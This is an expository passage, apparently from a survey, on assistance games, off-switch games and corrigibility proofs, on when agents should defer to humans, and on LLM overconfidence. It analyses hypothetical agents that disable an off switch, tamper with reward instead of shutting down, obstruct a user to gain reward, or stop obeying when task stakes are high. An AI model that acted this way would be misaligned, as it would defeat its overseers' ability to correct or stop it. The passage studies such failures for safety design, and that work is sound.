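Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that, when the robot gets a noisy signal of the user's preference, the user does best if the robot is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants. A designer could make the robot more uncertain so that it always defers, but this would leave the user worse off, especially when the robot has more actions to choose from. They also point out that in their game the switch is the robot's only source of information. If there were another, the robot might disable the switch, find out for itself whether the plan was good, and then decide.

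### Preferences the agent never considered

All these results assume that the prior gives the user's true preferences a probability above zero. Bayesian updating multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicted the user's behaviour, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there. Suppose the travel assistant assumes that every user loves either culture or nature, with equal probability, and that users turn down 10 per cent of the offers they like and 90 per cent of those they don't. A user who only wants to rest turns down museums. The assistant now gives nature a probability of 90 per cent and offers walks. When the user turns those down too, the probability returns to 50 per cent, and no number of refusals will make the assistant suggest a quiet hotel.

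A prior can also harm the user even if it gives the truth some probability. In the off-switch game, suppose a good plan is worth 10 to the user, a bad one −10, and switching the robot off 0. The robot is 99 per cent sure that its plan is good, but the real chance is 60 per cent, and the user errs 5 per cent of the time. The robot expects 9.8 from acting at once and 9.4 from waiting for the user's decision, so it acts, as the theory says is optimal. The user gets 2 on average, whereas waiting would have given 5.5.

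*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) objects that assistance games merely replace the problem of specifying a reward with that of specifying a prior over rewards. This is fair, but a slightly wrong prior is less of a problem than a slightly wrong fixed reward, because evidence can correct the prior as long as it gives the true reward some probability. Russell is similarly cautious in stating the corresponding theorem, which says that a robot that solves an assistance game has non-negative value to people under certain assumptions about what its prior covers and how biased that prior is.

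An agent can also watch for signs that its whole list of hypotheses is wrong. Under each of the assistant's two hypotheses, the refusal of both offers had only a 9 per cent chance, so it might have made the assistant doubt the list. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, note that a robot would typically lose confidence and choose not to act if the user did something very unlikely under every hypothesis. But preferences missing from the list may also produce behaviour that fits one of the wrong hypotheses, and then this check does not protect the user.

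### Misreading what the user does

An agent can draw the wrong conclusion from a user's behaviour even when its prior includes the user's true preferences. In an example from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, a user and a robot are building one of two Tetris shapes, X or Y. Two blocks are already in place, and the user places the next one. X needs that block at the side, while Y needs blocks at both the side and the top, so either place is equally good for the next one. The robot assumes that the user builds as if alone, so it expects a user who wants Y to choose the side half the time.

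Suppose the user wants X, and the robot's initial probability for X is 0.3. If the user puts the block at the side, Bayes' rule raises this to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.46. Y is still more likely, so the robot completes Y. If the user puts the block on top, the robot's probability for Y rises to 1, and it completes Y again. The user therefore cannot get X. The same happens whenever the robot's initial probability for Y is above two thirds. Assuming a more rational user doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes a user who never makes a mistake.

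In their solution, the robot expects the user to teach it. It imagines a user who foresees how the naive robot would react. If that user wanted Y, they would put the block on top, because this would leave the naive robot in no doubt. A block at the side must therefore mean X. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning produces an optimal pair of policies in games where both players can independently work out an unambiguous match between goals and actions. The robot then learns the goal in one step, whatever it believed at first.

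Critics of this approach worry about users who aren't trying to teach. In the example, a robot that always reads the side as X will misunderstand half of the users who want Y and place the block without thinking. If 30 per cent of users who don't teach want X, this robot builds the right shape for 65 per cent of them, while the naive robot, which always builds Y, does so for 70 per cent. When users do teach, the first robot gets every shape right. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot responds more to the user's actions whether or not its model is accurate, which gives the user more control. This seems a good reason to accept a few more errors, since a user who notices that the robot reads the side as X can adapt, while nothing the user does will change what the naive robot builds. This argument supports making the robot responsive, but the proof of optimality still holds only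 if the user behaves as the model predicts.

People may also reject a good suggestion because it is too much work to check. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, study assistants that suggest changes, such as edits to a program, which the user accepts or rejects. In their model, the probability of acceptance is

σ(κ × [ΔV − ρ × g(d)])

Here σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability and maps 0 to one half. ΔV is the improvement as the user would value it, and d is the size of the change. The function g gives the effort of checking a change of that size, ρ is how much this effort deters the user, and κ is how decisively the user responds. An assistant that leaves out the effort of checking will mistake a user's tiredness for a difference in tastes.

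Suppose a change of size d improves a travel plan by d, the effort is d², ρ is 0.5 and κ is 1. The user accepts a change of size 2 half the time, for an expected gain of 1, the most a single suggestion can achieve. They accept a change of size 3 only 18 per cent of the time, for an expected gain of about 0.55. But the answer to the larger suggestion provides about three times as much information about ρ, measured as Fisher information. Zhu and colleagues prove that under fairly general conditions, the user will probably reject the most informative suggestion. An assistant that always makes the suggestion most likely to succeed may therefore take longer to learn what its user can cope with.

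The planner looks two suggestions ahead and takes into account what it would learn from each possible answer. In simulations where the effort of checking suggestions was the main obstacle, it did better than planners that ignored this effort or looked only one step ahead. The simulated users followed this kind of response model, so the results support the planning method more than the account of human behaviour. The model also assumes that larger changes are harder to check, but someone may find a new itinerary easier to judge than a small change in the insurance terms.

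### A game with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

Most early experiments with assistance games used about ten possible goals or fewer, because the agent has to plan over everything it might come to believe. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tried a much larger game, in which an assistant helps a player build a house in Minecraft. Only the player can see the blueprint. With 11 × 10 × 10 positions and ten types of block, there are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Placing or removing a block correctly earns both the player and the assistant 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses them 1.

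PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, failed at this. At first almost every block the assistant placed was wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even with several adjustments, it built only about 7 per cent of the house. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the player from building.

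The paper's own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts the blueprint and the player's next moves from the game so far, and the assistant uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions, much as a chess program does. Working with a simulated player, the assistant built 27 per cent of the house and cut the player's building actions from 200 to 158.

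The assistant also needed a model of the player to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight, some of which tried to earn as many points as possible, while others imitated 18 recorded games by five people. The best-performing kind combined imitation with planning. Four of the eight show the differences:

| Model of the player | Error in predicting real players' moves | House finished after 5 minutes |
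|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking, PPO | 12.23 | 96% |
| Reward-seeking, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 44% |
| Real players | – | 42% |

The theorems are simpler when the user is assumed to be rational, but the assistants that trained with rational, reward-seeking players did worst when paired with the other user models. The algorithm and the game were the same for all the assistants, so this is direct evidence that the user model matters.

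Laidlaw and colleagues then had 16 people build a house under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's 1.7 and the human's 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were also impressed by how it learned from corrections. After a player removed one or two wrong blocks, it would remove the rest.

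The experiment shows that an approximate solution can be useful, but nobody has proved that AssistanceZero finds the best response. The experiment also met the premise about the prior by design, because the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses. A player with a blueprint knows exactly what they want, unlike most people planning a holiday.

### Preferences that change

In the basic game the user's preferences stay the same throughout. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, allow them to change from round to round and do without a prior. In each round the user sees their current preference and acts, and the assistant sees the action and responds. Over T rounds, the players' "assistance regret" is

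α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (total reward they earned)

with α at most 1. A user policy here gives an action for each preference, and an assistant policy gives a response to each user action. So the best pair amounts to a private language, together with what the assistant should do when it hears each word.

Trying every pair to find the best one is impractical, since 10 preferences and 10 actions for each player already give 10²⁰ pairs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues make the problem manageable by treating it as a choice of one response for each user action, where each new response adds less the more good ones the players already have. Methods for problems with such diminishing returns give α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, with regret that grows no faster than T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. If the players agree beforehand on how to read sequences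 of user actions as instructions, regret grows only as √T. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher α with regret that grows more slowly than T unless the problem classes RP and NP are the same, and computer scientists believe they are different.

So if the best pair would have earned 10,000, the theorem guarantees only about 6,300, minus the regret. That is the best possible worst-case guarantee for an efficient algorithm, but it still allows a large avoidable loss. The guarantee also requires the user to recalculate a good joint plan from past preferences and change it only rarely, so that the assistant can keep up. The assistant never sees the preference, but it does see the reward after each round. A travel assistant would need a source for that figure, and a star rating may not be accurate enough.

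The user's preferences may change in this model, but the whole sequence must be fixed before the first round. As with Hedge, the theorem doesn't cover an assistant whose bookings change what the user wants next. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits to learning when preferences can react to earlier rounds. Russell considers such changes a major open problem. He argues that the algorithms that select content for social media already make people more predictable to get more clicks.

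### Users who can't choose, and orders that come first

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon rebuild the off-switch game so that the robot learns from preferences the user reports. They prove that a robot always stays under the supervision of a fully rational user. With a user of limited rationality, it stays under supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty about the user's utility, which a system that outputs a single best estimate doesn't do.

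They then consider a user who can't rank two options, such as the two jobs from earlier. If the robot makes them choose each time, the user may pick one job today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes the user can rank every pair of options will treat the switch as an error. If it sees the user reverse their choice half the time, it will estimate p at 0.5, and in the off-switch game it would then act without asking, so forcing the user to choose ends up denying them a say. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the robot must be able to represent incomplete preferences. This seems right, though letting people answer "I can't choose" would already prevent much of the damage.

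Their last argument concerns orders to shut down. If obeying an order adds a fixed amount to the robot's utility, a sufficiently valuable task can outweigh it. For example, a robot that gets 100 points for obeying would ignore the order if finishing its task were worth 150. Benavoli and colleagues therefore give the order lexical priority, which means that the robot compares options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties. Such preferences are "non-Archimedean" because no amount of value from the task makes up for any loss of obedience. They violate the continuity axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern, so no ordinary utility function can represent them.

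Lexical priority solves the problem as stated, but it is awkward when obedience is a matter of probability. Suppose a busy assistant has a one in a million chance of missing an order and an idle one has none. Strict priority would keep the assistant idle forever. To avoid this, a designer would have to choose a threshold below which differences in risk are ignored.

### Obedience by weights

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gets a similar ordering from ordinary numbers. The agent is meant to meet five criteria that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. It should shut down when asked, not prevent people from pressing the shutdown button, not cause them to press it, create only successors that also obey, and otherwise pursue its task. Nayebi first proves that no single reward signal can ensure all of this in every environment where shutting down earns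 0 forever, some catastrophes mistakenly earn positive reward, and the agent can tamper with its reward to get more than twice the normal maximum. An agent that maximises reward in these environments does better by staying on and tampering than by shutting down.

Nayebi's agent instead adds up five separate utilities:

1. Deference is +1 for proposing an action and waiting, and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
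2. Switch access falls below 0 if the agent changes the chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness is +1 if everything the agent says is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact falls below 0 if the agent changes how well it could achieve a range of other goals.
5. Task value is what the user gets, and lies between −B and B.

Each utility has a smaller weight than the one before, and the gaps are large enough that later utilities cannot outweigh earlier ones. Nayebi proves that, in a single round, every optimal policy then waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects, and maximises task value only within these limits.

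With B = 10 and weights of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.01, the conditions hold if any irreversible action lowers the low-impact score by at least 0.5. Waiting instead of acting adds 8 to the total through deference, while the task can change the total by at most 0.2. In the off-switch game, the agent therefore waits even for a user who errs 90 per cent of the time. Waiting is worth −3 to that user and acting would have been worth 2, so an agent that solved the assistance game would have acted.

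Nayebi proves that a guarantee of obedience doesn't imply a guarantee of benefit, or the reverse. Ensuring that the user doesn't lose on average takes two more premises. "Vigilance" requires the user to switch the agent off whenever their evidence makes that the better choice, and "Caution" requires that an immediate shutdown would be worth at least 0 on average. The user who errs 90 per cent of the time violates Vigilance. Even with both premises, the guaranteed average is only 0, which a user might also get by never turning the agent on.

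The weights avoid the trouble with tiny risks, since the utilities trade off against each other at finite rates. But they work only because the task's value is bounded. With the weights above, a task would outweigh deference if its results could differ in value by more than 800, so an agent that badly overestimated the stakes might stop obeying. An advantage of the weights is that the agent's decision to wait doesn't depend on a model of the user's errors. They also avoid an odd result found by Garber and colleagues, in which giving the user more information can make an ordinary agent less willing to wait.

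A real agent would have to learn these utilities and would plan imperfectly. In the 2026 version, Nayebi states that the probability of disobeying, lying or having a forbidden impact is at most C × (planning error + 4 × model error), where C depends on the gaps between the weights. For the weights above, C is about 4. If both errors are 0.001, the bound is about 2 per cent, and if both are 0.01, it is about 20 per cent. The model error is the largest error over all possible histories, while tests of a trained network usually measure the average error over a collected set of cases. A network could therefore do very well on such tests and still be badly wrong when the user tries to switch the agent off.

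## When to act, ask or hand over the task

In the off-switch game, the robot waits because the user knows best what they want. An agent can also have reason to ask when the user's wishes are clear but someone else is better at fulfilling them. A travel assistant that gets most night train bookings wrong serves its user best by leaving them to a person. To do this, it has to know how often it fails.

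### The rule for handing over

An agent should do a task itself when

expected value of its own attempt > expected value of a human's attempt − cost of asking

Handing the task to the user is in effect one more skill in the agent's library, but it requires the user's effort. Suppose a successful booking is worth 10 to the user and a failed one is worth 0. The user would succeed 95 per cent of the time, but their effort would take 2 off the value, so handing the task back is worth 9.5 − 2 = 7.5. The agent should make the booking itself if its chance of success is above 75 per cent.

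Suppose the assistant's chance of success is 60 per cent but it estimates 80. It goes ahead, expecting to give the user 8, but gives 6 on average, which is 1.5 less than the user would have had by doing the job. If it overestimates every chance by 20 points, it wrongly keeps every task where its real chance is between 55 and 75 per cent, and the user loses up to 2 on each. In general, the loss from one wrong decision to keep a task is at most the value of the task multiplied by the overestimate. Underestimates do similar harm, because the user has to do work that the assistant would have done well.

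The designer could easily correct a constant overestimate of 20 percentage points by raising the threshold from 75 to 95 per cent. The assistant would then make the same decisions as one with accurate estimates. But if the assistant estimates 80 per cent for every task, no threshold helps, because it will either keep all of them or hand over all of them. So the rule needs estimates that separate the tasks an agent can do from those it can't, and that are either about right on average or correctable by the designer.

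### How well language models predict their own success

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested both properties. They first asked language models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from the others. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although the Claude models showed a trend of improvement.

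In a second experiment, the models received nine work contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. A success earned $1 and a failure cost $1. Barkan and colleagues chose tasks that a model had an even chance of being able to do. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model that predicted its own success perfectly would earn an average of $0.50 per contract. The models saw the results of their earlier contracts, so they had a chance to learn.

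GPT 4.1 hardly changed its estimates, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the time, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious without getting better at telling which tasks it could do. Caution raises profit as long as an agent has some idea of which contracts to drop. For example, a model that accepts half of the contracts and succeeds at 70 per cent of those earns $0.20 per contract. Even the models that improved still predicted success more than half of the time, after failing at about half of the tasks they had tried.

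Barkan and colleagues also found that all the models chose roughly as an expected-utility maximiser with the same estimates would. The models applied the rule for handing over more or less correctly, but their estimates were wrong. Better estimates would therefore help directly, while training the models to decide more rationally would gain little.

Agents don't necessarily judge their chances of success better once they are well into a task. Barkan and colleagues tested ten models on 500 longer programming tasks, asking for a new estimate after each use of a tool. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went along, and only GPT 4o became substantially less so. Only four of the ten were significantly better at telling success from failure after finishing than at the first step. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

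*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports gaps of up to 55 percentage points between predicted and actual success, even when the agents had finished their work. The largest was for a Gemini model, which predicted success 77 per cent of the time but succeeded only 22 per cent of the time. In the booking example, an assistant that was 77 per cent sure would go ahead, because 7.7 is more than 7.5. If its real success rate were 22 per cent, going ahead would be worth only 2.2 to its user. Adversarial prompting narrowed the gap but didn't close it, and the study concludes that high-stakes work still needs human oversight.

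The newest models that Barkan and colleagues tested, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025, so the figures may not hold for later models. The figures also come almost entirely from programming. Still, a designer who wants to use the rule with a current agent should measure its success rates rather than rely on its own estimates.

### Robots that learn how much to do alone

An agent can also learn when to act from how people respond to it. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) presents a planning method for robots and self-driving cars that need occasional human help. A competence-aware system combines three models.

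The domain model describes the task as a search for the lowest-cost route to a goal. It is much like a Markov decision process, but with a goal state and with costs instead of rewards. The autonomy model lists the robot's possible levels of independence, the cost of acting at each level, and the levels allowed for each action in each state. The human feedback model describes how a person might respond, how likely each response is, the cost of the person's effort, and what happens if the person takes over.

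Basich and colleagues use four levels:

| Level | What the human does | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Performs the action | The human's action determines the next state |
| Verified | Approves or refuses beforehand | The robot acts if the human approves; otherwise nothing changes |
| Supervised | Watches and can take over | The robot acts unless the human overrides it |
| Unsupervised | Nothing | The robot acts |

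In the combined planning problem, each action includes a choice of level. The robot might decide, for instance, to open a door under supervision. Its state includes the level it just used. The cost of each step combines the costs of the action and the level with the cost to the human, in the simplest case as a weighted sum. The robot looks for the plan with the lowest expected total cost among those that use only permitted levels.

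Suppose, as an illustration, that an attempt to open a door costs the robot 1, and that a human can open it at a cost of 5. Asking for approval costs 2 and having someone watch costs 1.5. If the robot fails without supervision, it damages the door at a further cost of 30. The human approves exactly the attempts that would succeed, and opens the door in the other cases. The expected costs are:

| Door | Robot's success rate | No autonomy | Verified | Supervised | Unsupervised |
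|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 99% | 5 | 3.04 | 2.54 | 1.3 |
| Medium | 90% | 5 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 4 |
| Heavy | 10% | 5 | 6.6 | 6.1 | 28 |

The robot should open light doors alone, open medium ones under supervision and leave heavy ones to the human. Basich and colleagues call the best level for an action the system's competence at it. Formally, the competence for action a in state s is

the level l with the lowest q(s, (a, l); λ_H)

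where q is the expected total cost of taking the action at that level and planning optimally from then on, and λ_H gives the true probabilities of the human's responses.

Competence in this sense depends on both the robot and the human. If a human wrongly believed that the robot couldn't open light doors and overrode every attempt, supervision would cost 6.5 and verification 7. If the robot weren't allowed to act unsupervised, its best choice would then be to leave the doors to the human, even though it could open 99 per cent of them. Basich and colleagues accept that, as a consequence, a system is only as competent as the human in charge believes it to be.

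The robot has to learn how the human responds, and it can learn about a new level of autonomy only by trying it. Basich and colleagues use "gated exploration", in which the robot must get a human's permission before it uses a level that its autonomy model doesn't yet allow. It is more likely to try a neighbouring level if it expects that level to carry a low penalty.

They prove that a system of this kind will eventually use the best level for every action in every state, whatever it first believed about the human. The theorem assumes that:

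1. The human nearly always responds in the same way to the same request.
2. The probabilities of the responses depend only on the current situation and stay the same over time.
3. The robot keeps encountering every combination of situation and action, and its estimates of the responses converge.
4. The robot can get from its initial level to the best one by steps that the human would permit.

The second condition implies that the human knows the robot well from the start, which Basich and colleagues concede may be unrealistic. They answer that the human's responses will become consistent as the human watches the robot, provided that the robot's abilities stay fixed, which excludes a robot that keeps learning new skills. Under the fourth condition, initial permissions that are too strict may put the best level out of reach, while permissions that are too loose may let the robot do something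 dangerous while it is still learning. Basich and colleagues suggest being strict where failure would be serious, such as near pedestrians, and more generous on a quiet motorway.

The theorem gives no time limit, but in simulations learning was fairly quick. A delivery robot had to get across a campus with road crossings and coloured doors, and the meaning of the colours differed from building to building. When the robot repeated a single delivery, it changed its behaviour as follows:

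| Share of actions at each level | At the start | Delivery 25 | Delivery 100 | Delivery 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | 12.5% | 25% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Verified | 45.8% | 12.5% | none | none |
| Supervised | none | 50% | none | none |
| Unsupervised | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

By the 150th delivery, it was using the best level in nearly all the states it could still reach, and in about 90 per cent of all states. It had stopped visiting the other states, so it learned nothing more about them. With random destinations, it used the best level in about 95 per cent of all states after 150 deliveries and close to 100 per cent after 450. It needed about 275 human responses in the first case and 375 with random destinations. A simulated car that had to pass an obstacle by using the oncoming lane reached almost 90 per cent with fewer than 60 responses.

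### Features the robot doesn't consider

A robot can use the best level everywhere and still need a lot of help. Suppose it can push doors open but can't pull them open, and doesn't distinguish between the two kinds. If a human approves only the push doors, the responses will seem random to the robot. It will converge on the best level for doors in general, which may mean asking for help with every door. This still satisfies the theorem, much as an agent with one poor skill can satisfy a guarantee to make the best of its skills.

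In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020), Basich, Svegliato and colleagues assume that the human is consistent, so they take this apparent randomness as a sign that the human is considering something the robot ignores. Their algorithm picks a situation where the human's responses are unpredictable and looks for unused sensor data that correlates with them. It then trains a new model of the human with the extra feature, and keeps the feature if the new model predicts responses sufficiently better on unseen data. For example, a human might approve half of the robot's attempts to open doors. Once the robot takes the size of the door into account, it may find that the human approves every attempt at a light door and none at a heavy one.

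They tested this on a similar campus, where the robot initially considered only the traffic at crossings and whether doors were open. The simulated human also considered visibility at the crossings, door size and whether doors opened by pushing or pulling. Five per cent of the human's responses were random. In one building the colour of a door always matched its size, so the algorithm might easily have picked the wrong feature. With random destinations, the improved robot came to use the best level in nearly all states, while the ordinary one gained only a few percentage points. With a single repeated delivery, the ordinary robot used the best level in less than 40 per cent of the states it had visited, more than 40 points behind the improved one. It had also asked for over 100 more responses.

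When the improved robot repeated a single delivery, it used only one crossing, so it didn't find the missing feature of the crossings. It also can't find a feature that its sensors don't record. The method relies on a human who knows the robot's abilities well enough to stop it from attempting what it can't do, so the robot mostly learns its limits from that person.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

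The theorem on levels of autonomy assumes that the robot keeps meeting every situation, which it can't do after an irreversible mistake such as driving into a river. Suppose an agent can press only one of two identical buttons, with no second try. One gives the user 10 points and the other gives 0, so a guess is worth 5 on average. If the agent can ask someone who knows the right button, and asking takes away 1 point, asking is worth 9. Asking is better than guessing as long as it takes away fewer than 5 points. If it takes away 1, it is better even if the adviser is right only 61 per cent of the time.

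*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a longer version of this problem to show that a learner can't guarantee low regret alone. In one environment, action *a* earns a reward of 1 at every step, but taking action *b* even once leads to a trap, where the reward is 0 forever. In a second environment, *a* and *b* swap roles. The agent has to choose its first action before it has learned anything. If it chooses *a* with probability *q*, it falls into the trap with probability 1 − *q* in the first environment and *q* in the second. At least one of these probabilities is a half or more. Over 10,000 steps, the agent's expected regret is therefore about 5,000 or more in at least one of the two environments, and it grows in proportion to the number of steps.

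More computing power or a cleverer algorithm would not change this argument. A prior does give the agent a reason to choose. An agent that is 95 per cent sure the left button is the good one can press it and expect 9.5, which is more than it would get by asking. But this guarantee holds only on average under the prior, and the user still gets nothing if the good button is the one on the right.

Most guarantees in reinforcement learning avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes, or traps. Some hold only if the agent can recover from every mistake. Others apply only when the agent is reset to its starting state after each episode, so that no trap lasts. A third kind compares the agent only with what it could still have achieved from the state it had reached, so a trap adds no regret once the agent is in it. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for such guarantees try actions at random,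 so they eventually enter every trap they encounter. Q-learning is an example, since its convergence theorem requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often.

This may be harmless in a game or a simulation, but it isn't acceptable for a spacecraft or a surgical robot unless the agent can learn in a simulation that captures everything that matters. Otherwise, it needs knowledge that doesn't come from its own mistakes. A designer can write some of this down in advance, for instance as a list of forbidden actions or one policy known to be safe. But much of what people know about danger is hard to write down, so Kosoy lets the agent get it from an adviser while it acts.

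### An adviser who avoids traps

In Kosoy's "delegative reinforcement learning", the agent can act or delegate to the adviser at each step. If it delegates, it sees what the adviser does and what happens. The adviser doesn't have to be very good. In every state, they must never take an action that destroys value in the long run, and they must take an action that is optimal in the long run with probability greater than some number ε. The travel assistant's adviser could be someone who never deals with fraudulent agencies but only occasionally finds the best trip.

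The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the adviser's behaviour. The algorithm works as follows:

1. At the start of each interval, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and follows a policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true.
2. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis allows that the adviser might take the same action. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
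3. It updates the probabilities after every step and permanently drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

The check works because the adviser never enters a trap, so an action the adviser might take can't lead to one. In the example with actions a and b, the two hypotheses disagree about which action the adviser would take, so neither action passes the check and the agent delegates. Once the agent sees the adviser choose a, it can drop the hypothesis under which a is the trap, and after this single delegation it can act alone.

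Kosoy's theorem bounds an agent's regret and delegations in terms of its planning horizon h = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If h is large enough, total regret grows no faster than h^(3/4), and with high probability the number of delegations grows no faster than h^(1/4). So if the horizon becomes 10,000 times as long, the bound on regret becomes 1,000 times as large and the bound on delegations 10 times as large. The average loss per step shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows, because total regret grows more slowly than the horizon.

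The guarantee is relative to the best possible policy, so the agent can end up performing much better than its adviser. An agent that always delegated would have no such guarantee, because if every action is safe, even someone who acts at random counts as a suitable adviser, and copying them forever would be a poor strategy.

The theorem covers only environments with finitely many states, and one of the agent's hypotheses must be true. The bounds grow quickly with the number of hypotheses N, roughly as N^1.5. With 100 hypotheses this factor is 1,000, and if we ignore the other factors, the bound on regret rules nothing out until the horizon exceeds 10¹² steps. The designer must also set the algorithm's parameters in advance for a particular horizon. Kosoy proved that advice can restore a guarantee, but the bounds are far too weak for a practical system.

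### Situations that never repeat

If there are finitely many states, an agent could eventually ask about every one of them. Outside a simulation, exactly the same situation hardly ever occurs twice, so the agent has to apply advice about one situation to others. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers an agent that faces T situations one after another and can ask a mentor what to do in any of them. Its only aim is to avoid catastrophe, defined in the paper as any irreparable harm, including a car crash or a serious medical error.

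The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the chances in each round. An agent with a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 rounds. The guarantee therefore has to make the total extra risk, compared with the adviser's, go to zero as T grows, because a shrinking average risk per round isn't enough.

Plaut and colleagues first prove that this is impossible in general. If the number of questions grows more slowly than T, in the worst case an agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the long run, even when its adviser never would. In their construction, the situations are random points on a line divided into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other carries a small risk, and asking about one section reveals nothing about the others.

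Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, so the agent has to guess in about 900,000 rounds and guesses wrong in about 450,000. Even if a wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, that many wrong guesses leave the agent with about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

A guarantee becomes possible with two premises. The first is "local generalization", which allows the agent to reuse advice in similar situations. If the adviser recommends an action in situation x′, taking that action in situation x changes the chance of safety by at most

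L × (distance between x and x′)

compared with what the adviser would do in x, where L is a fixed number. The second premise is that the adviser follows a fixed policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn. The usual measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. "Accept any fare below some limit" describes a class with a VC dimension of 1, since no such policy accepts a high fare and refuses a lower one. The VC dimension must be finite, and the situations must not be too concentrated in any small region. If an opponent can pick the exact situations, the class has to meet a stricter condition.

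The algorithm uses a version of Hedge to choose among the policies that the adviser might be following. It occasionally asks the adviser at random to keep this choice up to date. It also asks before taking an action if the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the adviser took that action. Hedge keeps the number of mistakes small, and the distance rule limits the harm from each one.

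If describing a situation takes n dimensions, the total extra risk over T rounds shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). With one dimension, a million rounds and all constants and logarithms left out, the agent makes about 100 mistakes and asks about 100,000 questions. Each mistake adds a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, for a total of at most 1 per cent. Over a billion rounds, the total extra risk falls to 0.1 per cent, and the agent asks in about 3 per cent of rounds instead of 10. This doesn't mean that the same agent becomes safer the longer it operates, because its settings have to be chosen for the length of the run.

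An agent that only avoids catastrophe may be of little use. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to an agent that must also earn reward, in an environment that has infinitely many states, may contain traps and never resets. The paper defines regret as the total reward the adviser would earn minus the total the agent earns, when both start in the same state. If the agent falls into a trap that the adviser would have avoided, every later step adds to its regret.

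The proof divides this regret into the loss from taking worse actions than the adviser would in the same states and the loss from reaching worse states. An action borrowed from a similar situation changes the probabilities of the next state only slightly, but that change could reduce the agent's reward by up to one unit at every remaining step. Total regret is therefore at most T + 1 times the bound on irreversible harm. If that bound shrinks toward zero as T grows, regret grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per step also goes to zero.

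Both regret and the number of questions grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The premises are much the same as before, except that local generalization now applies to the probabilities of the next state. The adviser doesn't need to be optimal, but the agent learns only from the adviser's actions and never uses the rewards, so the theorem guarantees only that it will do nearly as well as the adviser. For example, a surgical robot advised by a mediocre surgeon might become only a mediocre surgeon itself. Kosoy's agent, by contrast, can outdo an adviser who is merely safe.

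The main practical obstacle is the number of questions the agent has to ask. Ignoring constants, the formula gives about 32,000 questions over a million steps with one dimension, and about 530,000 with ten, which is more than one for every two steps. The average would fall to one question per hundred steps only after 10⁸ steps with one dimension and 10⁴⁴ with ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds barely improve on constant questioning when there are many dimensions. They suggest giving the agent recorded examples at the start so it doesn't have to learn everything by asking.

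This agent never has to estimate its own chance of success, so it avoids the overconfidence found in language models. It does need a reliable measure of similarity. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on X-rays usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimetres, a good measure would have to treat them as very different. Otherwise, the agent would reuse the advice for the smaller spot without asking. The theorem assumes that the agent can measure similarity perfectly. In practice, this corresponds to recognising unfamiliar inputs, which Plaut and colleagues describe as a major open problem.

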